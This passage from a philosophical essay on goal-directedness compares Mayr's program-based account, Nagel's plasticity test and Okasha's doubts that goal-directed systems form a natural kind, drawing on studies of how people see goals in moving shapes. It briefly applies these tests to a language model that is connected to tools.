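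On Mayr's 1992 view, both programs would be mere analogs because they are artifacts. Nicholson's distinction between two kinds of purposiveness may explain the appeal of this view. He says that organisms and machines both work toward ends, but that organisms are intrinsically purposive and machines extrinsically so. On the usual understanding of these terms, an organism's activity serves the organism, while a machine's serves its makers or users. A chess program, for example, gains nothing by winning. But this distinction concerns whom the pursuit of an end serves, so it presupposes that the process is directed at an end. Mayr could add intrinsic purposiveness to his test, but the presence of a program wouldn't establish it.

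### One reply and many

The last two rows of the table can describe the same language model with the same weights. A user might ask it once how to repair a faulty program, then connect it to software that lets it edit the files and run the tests. The result of Nagel's test can then change, because the model can now correct a failed repair.

Mayr's verdict should change much less. The weights are the same in both cases, so any blueprint of the goal in them is too. The software adds instructions for carrying out actions and returning results, but Mayr would probably call these executive mechanisms, which is what he called feedback. If the prompt supplies the blueprint, it can do so for a single reply too.

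Investigators could in principle apply Mayr's test to a model before anyone connects it to anything, but researchers can't yet read a model's weights well enough to do this. Nagel's test is available now, but its result applies to a whole system in particular surroundings, so developers would have to repeat it whenever they gave the model new tools.

### Whether these systems form a natural kind

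Okasha doubts Mayr and Nagel's shared assumption that there is a real class of goal-directed things to define. A natural kind is a class whose members share something in nature that explains their other common features. Gold is a natural kind because every gold atom has 79 protons. Goal-directed systems may be more like jade, which is not a natural kind because the name covers two different minerals that look alike.

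Okasha notes that "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology and is uncommon in the general biological literature, though neuroscientists and psychologists use it often. "Function" is common throughout biology. He grants that this proves little, since biologists can describe goals without using the term "goal-directed".

His better argument is that the supposed members of the class have little in common. They include the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature, migration, writing an article and the running of an engine. All of them reliably reach some endpoint despite disturbances, but the explanations are quite different. Okasha says that understanding how a tadpole becomes a frog does nothing to explain how a salamander regrows a leg or how a salmon finds its stream.

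This claim is too strong for some of the systems in the table. The bacterium restores its CheA activity through what engineers call integral control, in which a correction keeps building up until the error is zero. Many cars use it to hold their speed on a hill. Knowing how such controllers behave helped biologists understand why the bacterium returns so exactly to its normal rate of tumbling, even though a car and a bacterium have no parts in common.

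Nagel could therefore say that goal-directed systems share a form of organization, and that this is enough to support some general explanations. But systems with feedback control are a narrower class than the one he defined. Feedback control leaves out the heater with only an outdoor sensor, and nobody has shown that it covers everything in a tadpole's development. For Mayr, a shared kind of program would unite goal-directed processes. Okasha accepts that they would form a natural kind if Mayr were right about programs, but he doesn't think Mayr is right.

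### Whether people project goals onto nature

Okasha suggests that if nothing in the systems unites them, people's reactions to them might. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's change into a frog and an immune system's production of T cells would then belong together only because each seems to people as if someone were aiming at the result. The intentional view requires the causes of a process to resemble a real intention, whereas Okasha's suggestion requires only that the process give observers this impression.

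Psychologists have found that people see goals very readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from each other.

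This tendency begins early. In a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, one-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. Some infants saw the small circle make the same jump, and others saw it go straight to the large one. Those who saw the jump looked longer, although they had already seen it many times, which suggests that it surprised them. They seemed to expect the circle to take the most direct route available.

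Scientists can also mistakenly see purpose in nature. In a 2013 study, Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Those who had only about three seconds for each judgment accepted more of these false explanations than those who could take their time. They still did well on control statements, so they weren't simply guessing. But the explanations concerned the functions of things, which are different from goals, and Mayr and Nagel had years to consider their examples.

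The experiments show that people sometimes see goals where there are none. They don't show that goals never exist, just as seeing faces in clouds doesn't show that nobody has a face. According to Okasha, the ethologist David McFarland took the stronger view that even human behavior isn't genuinely goal-directed, and argued that natural selection has programmed people to believe it is. This view makes projection harder to explain, because people would have no real goals of their own to project.

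Mayr denied that borrowing the word "program" from computing attributes human qualities to organisms. He can also reply that his test doesn't rely on how a process looks. The students were wrong about the triangles in the film because the triangles contain no program, while a gosling contains something that differs according to what it met after hatching. This is a good reply where biologists can find the program without relying on how the behavior looks. It fails where they infer the program only from behavior that looks goal-directed, because the same bias could then lead them to see a program that isn't there.

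Nagel can reply that an experimenter should disturb the system. If she holds a stick in front of the screen, the triangle's image passes straight over it, whereas a dog chasing a ball goes around a stick in its path. An observer may react to the film and the dog in the same way, but only the dog compensates for the disturbance, so Nagel's test can correct the bias that Okasha worries about. The one-year-olds' expectations suggest that this bias is partly a response to plasticity, so even untrained judgments may reflect a real feature of the system.

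A defender of projection could reply to this last point that Nagel may have chosen plasticity and persistence because they make people see a goal, so that his definition describes what triggers a human reaction. Experiments would still show objectively which systems have these properties, but calling those systems "goal-directed" would add nothing. Nagel could accept much of this, because he thought explanations by goals could be restated as ordinary causal explanations. He would lose a convenient word but keep the facts about compensation.

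Bedau's point about undiscovered species works less well against Okasha's suggestion, because people would see a goal in such an animal's behavior if they met it. Many philosophers similarly hold that a flower in an empty forest is red because it would look red to a normal observer.

Even if people project goals onto organisms, some projections fit better than others. Okasha gives the example of an ant infected with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Each evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws on the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant does serves its own survival would misunderstand the climb. Okasha is writing about evolutionary interests, not goal-directedness in Mayr's or Nagel's sense. He argues that treating an organism as an agent with one overall goal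 works only when its traits have evolved to serve the same end. They usually have, so treating organisms as agents reflects a real pattern even if they don't literally want anything.
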